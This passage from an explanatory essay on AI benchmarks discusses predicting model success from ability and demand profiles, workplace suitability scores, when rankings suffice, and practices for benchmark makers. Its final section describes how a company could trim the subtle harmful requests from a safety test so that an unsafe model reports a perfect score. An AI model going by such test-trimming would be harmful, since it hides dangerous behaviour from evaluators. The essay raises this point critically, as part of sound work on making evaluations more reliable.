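On familiar benchmarks, the ratings separated solved items from failed ones no better than Llama did. But their probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, differing by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for Llama. Training also took 4 seconds per model instead of 300 hours. The ratings had a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where the word codes did no better than chance. A predictor trained on the wording of questions can learn to recognize which benchmark a question comes from, which doesn't help with a benchmark it has never seen.

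But the single difficulty rating also worked well on new benchmarks, where it gave about four fifths of the improvement over chance that the full set of ratings did. The case for 18 separate ratings is therefore weaker on unfamiliar benchmarks, where we most need predictions.

Some of the success in predicting whether a model will solve items from familiar benchmarks also has little to do with abilities. A predictor that used only an item's atypicality (how unusual it is), its volume (how long it is) and the chance of guessing the answer scored 0.74 on unseen items, though it dropped to 0.64 on new benchmarks.

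### What the 88% refers to

On Microsoft's website, the ADeLe Team reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's result on unseen items from familiar tasks, which was 0.88 on the measure in the table. This means that, given one item GPT-4o solved and one it failed, the predictor gives the solved item a higher chance of success 88% of the time.

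A score of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right. GPT-4o solved 71% of the collection, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time. The prediction score for GPT-4o was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

Predictions for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, were much worse on new benchmarks, where their score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to a lack of varied items, including very hard ones that strong models would fail. Current models are far stronger than o1, so predicting their failures would probably require much harder items.

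### Comparing the two profiles directly

The random forest learns from a model's past answers and never sees the model's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success by comparing abilities with demands in a formula:

S = [(σ(a₁ − d₁)^r + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

Here a is the model's ability on each scale, d is the item's demand, g is the chance of guessing correctly, and σ is the logistic function from item response theory. When r is 1, S is an ordinary average. Lower values of r give more weight to the scales where the model falls short.

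The best of the three versions they tested, with r = 0.25, scored 0.76 on average, only slightly above the single difficulty rating. One likely reason is that averaging can hide a single demand that the system can't meet. In the earlier example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the second demand should make the system fail, but the formula (without the guessing term) gives it a 57% chance of success. Multiplying the four chances instead would give 7%. Even so, comparing the two profiles with this formula gives a rough forecast, with about three quarters of the trained predictor's improvement over chance.

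### Predicting from other models' answers

BenchMIRT learns about a question from other models' answers to it, so, unlike ADeLe, it can't make predictions for a question that no model has attempted. Ai2 reports that BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers hidden from it. A simpler method, which assumes that a model does as well on each question as on the benchmark overall, was right 70% of the time.

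That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating abilities. If a model solves 70% of a benchmark, the simpler method predicts that it will succeed even on a question that every other model failed. A statistical model with a single ability would have been a better baseline, because it avoids this mistake by also estimating each question's difficulty. Stewart and colleagues used such a baseline on HarmBench, and separating abilities improved the predictions modestly.

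Ai2 also found that a plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly hidden questions. This is expected, because a random selection of questions has nearly the same mix of demands as the rest of the benchmark. A profile is more useful when the mix changes. For example, the averages of models A and B on the cooking test predict another tie, but their profiles show that A would score higher on a test with a larger share of knowledge items.

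### From test items to office work

Employers face a similar prediction problem when they decide which tasks to give an AI system. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. Suppose an office receives 100 requests a day. One system fails 15 of them, all involving floor plans, and another fails 8 at random. The office can send the floor plans to a person and leave the rest to the first system, but someone has to check all 100 of the second system's answers.

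Prunty and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities, including working memory and the ability to work out what other people think. They rated existing benchmark items in the same way as ADeLe and used the results to profile six AI systems. Rating every office task this way would have been impractical, so they asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work. They measure a system's suitability for a task by weighting its level on each capability by that importance.

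A weight shows how much an ability matters to a task, but not the minimum level the task requires. Suppose planning a banquet gets a weight of 0.8 for planning and 0.2 for knowledge of allergies. A system at level 5 in planning and 0 in allergies scores 4, while a system at level 3 in both scores 3. The first system scores higher even though it could serve a guest food they are allergic to. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't test whether a system meets a minimum level. They recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to try out, rather than to replace the trials.

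They also found that different workplace activities relied on much the same core capabilities. The more similar the weights, the less the scores and the ranking of systems can change from task to task. A single score might then lead to many of the same decisions as a demand profile.

A profile measured without tools also can't show how a model would do with a search engine or a spreadsheet. Epoch AI tested work with tools more directly by giving each of six models a workspace, a Google account and 11 tasks from Epoch's own operations. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. A trial like this includes the tools and covers the whole job, but an employer can learn little from it about how a model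 would do on another task with different demands.

### When a ranking is enough

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) is an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He has also studied why they drove progress anyway.

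Part of the answer is plausibly that benchmarks can rank methods. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other programs on ImageNet by a wide margin, which helped convince researchers to switch to deep neural networks. Raji and colleagues were right that ImageNet was a poor sample of everything people can see, and nobody had shown that it measured vision in general. But researchers needed to know which method worked better, and they could learn that from the ranking. If benchmarks are mainly for choosing between methods or models, a wrong label may do little harm.

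How much the mixture of items affects a ranking depends on the models being compared. Suppose model C solves 90% of knowledge items and 80% of planning items, while model D solves 60% and 50%. C leads by 30 points on any mixture of the two, so it ranks first whether the test is labelled "knowledge" or "planning". For models A and B, however, the order depends on the mixture. A ranking is therefore safest when one model is better at everything, as a new model often is compared with one from several years earlier.

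People usually choose between models that are much closer than that. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Mantell and Stewart report that the two models were also tied at 171 on its cybersecurity version. These scores can't help anyone choose between them, though the models may still differ on a particular kind of work. But a buyer who can run both models on a good sample of the actual work doesn't need a demand profile, because the ranking on that sample is enough to choose by without naming the ability it measures.

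### When it is not enough

A ranking doesn't show whether any of the models has a dangerous ability. Three models would rank the same whether they solved 3%, 2% and 1% of a set of hacking tasks or 93%, 92% and 91%. A company deciding whether to release the top model needs to know that model's level of ability.

What the model lacks also matters, because a low score is less reassuring if an attacker could easily supply the missing part. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, hints and a better environment raised the number of hacking challenges a model solved from 39 to 73. A demand profile can suggest which kind of help to try, but it can't establish that a model is safe, especially since the predictions got worse for the strongest model on new benchmarks.

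A ranking doesn't show why a model failed, so a company whose model ranks last on BBQ can't tell from it whether to work on bias or reasoning. Rating the questions' demands would draw attention to both possibilities, and an experiment could then separate them. For example, Ai2 describes a BBQ question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. If the model makes the same mistake when both people are the same age, an age stereotype is unlikely to be the cause.

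### What benchmark makers can do

A benchmark's makers can make its label easier to check by stating in advance what the benchmark should show and why. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach from educational testing, where it is called evidence-centred design. The makers first decide who will use the results and for what purpose. They then make five kinds of decision, and must describe each choice, justify it and support it with evidence. The table shows these decisions for a test of dinner planning.

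| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | "Planning" means ordering given steps so that every dish is ready on time |
| Content | Items supply all the cooking times, and cooks confirm that no other facts are needed |
| Adaptation | Every model gets the same instructions and a second try if the format is wrong |
| Assembly | The test has enough items with 3, 6 and 12 dishes to tell good planners from excellent ones |
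| Evidence | A program checks the schedules, and the scores agree with results in a real kitchen |

Asking for evidence can expose items that don't fit the label. Liu and colleagues cite an item in a stereotype benchmark which states that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. This is true, so a model that prefers the sentence isn't necessarily showing prejudice. When they applied their 20-question worksheet to BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, they found that the makers often gave no justification or evidence for their choices. The method overlaps with Bean and colleagues' recommendations, but it requires support at every stage of the design. Filling in the worksheet takes time, and a maker could still do it after seeing the results.

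Makers can also publish how each model did on each item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare an overall score to an exam average published without the results for individual questions. A rise in a benchmark's average score doesn't show whether models have improved or the questions have leaked into their training data. Results for each item offer some clues. An item that suddenly becomes easy while similar ones stay hard may have leaked, and one that strong models fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong reference answer.

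*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used the responses of 114 models to search seven benchmarks for wrong reference answers. About 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. Some of the errors came from older datasets whose labels the benchmarks' makers had reused unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection of such data, OpenEval. But publishing questions makes it easier for models to train on them. The makers of a private benchmark could instead publish a table showing which items each model got right, with a code and demand ratings for each item but not its text. Outsiders could then look for separate abilities and test predictions, though they would have to trust the ratings.

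Outside reviewers can also check benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart announced four new verdicts from Epoch AI's reviews of published benchmarks, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch lacked enough information to reach a verdict on four others. These reviews are too few to estimate how many benchmarks are flawed, but the four without a verdict show that reviewers depend on what benchmark makers disclose. A one-word verdict also needs an explanation, because wrong reference answers and an overly broad label are different problems. The auditors of EBR-bench, for example, praised the game but doubted that it measured learning.

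Of these three measures, publishing item-level results would probably help most with doubtful labels, because many researchers could then test the labels in different ways without waiting for the benchmark's makers or a single reviewer.

### Shorter tests and weaker tests

Profiles take more work to produce than a single score. Someone has to rate every item on every scale, and each new model has to answer thousands of items before ADeLe can predict its results. Item analysis can reduce this work by finding redundant items. Zhou and colleagues cut their collection from 16,108 items to 6,179 and got nearly the same ability profiles. Ai2 found that a tenth of the questions generally gave nearly the same picture of which models were stronger. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could predict performance on their safety benchmarks from 1% to 3% of the questions. Those benchmarks have just over 5,000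 questions, so the subset is about 50 to 150, few enough for a developer to train a model on all of them if they became public.

The same analysis can make a safety test useless. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests. A safe model refuses them all and scores 100%, while an unsafe one refuses the 80 crude requests, complies with the 20 subtle ones, and scores 80%. Item analysis would identify the 20 subtle requests as the most informative, and a company that removed them could report 100% for the unsafe model.

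Ai2 acknowledges this risk but thinks the added transparency is worth it, partly because existing tools already let people trim tests in similar ways. Publishing results for each item also provides some protection. If a company reports only a percentage, nobody outside can see that it left out 20 requests, but a reviewer with the full list of items and the company's result for each one would notice the gap.
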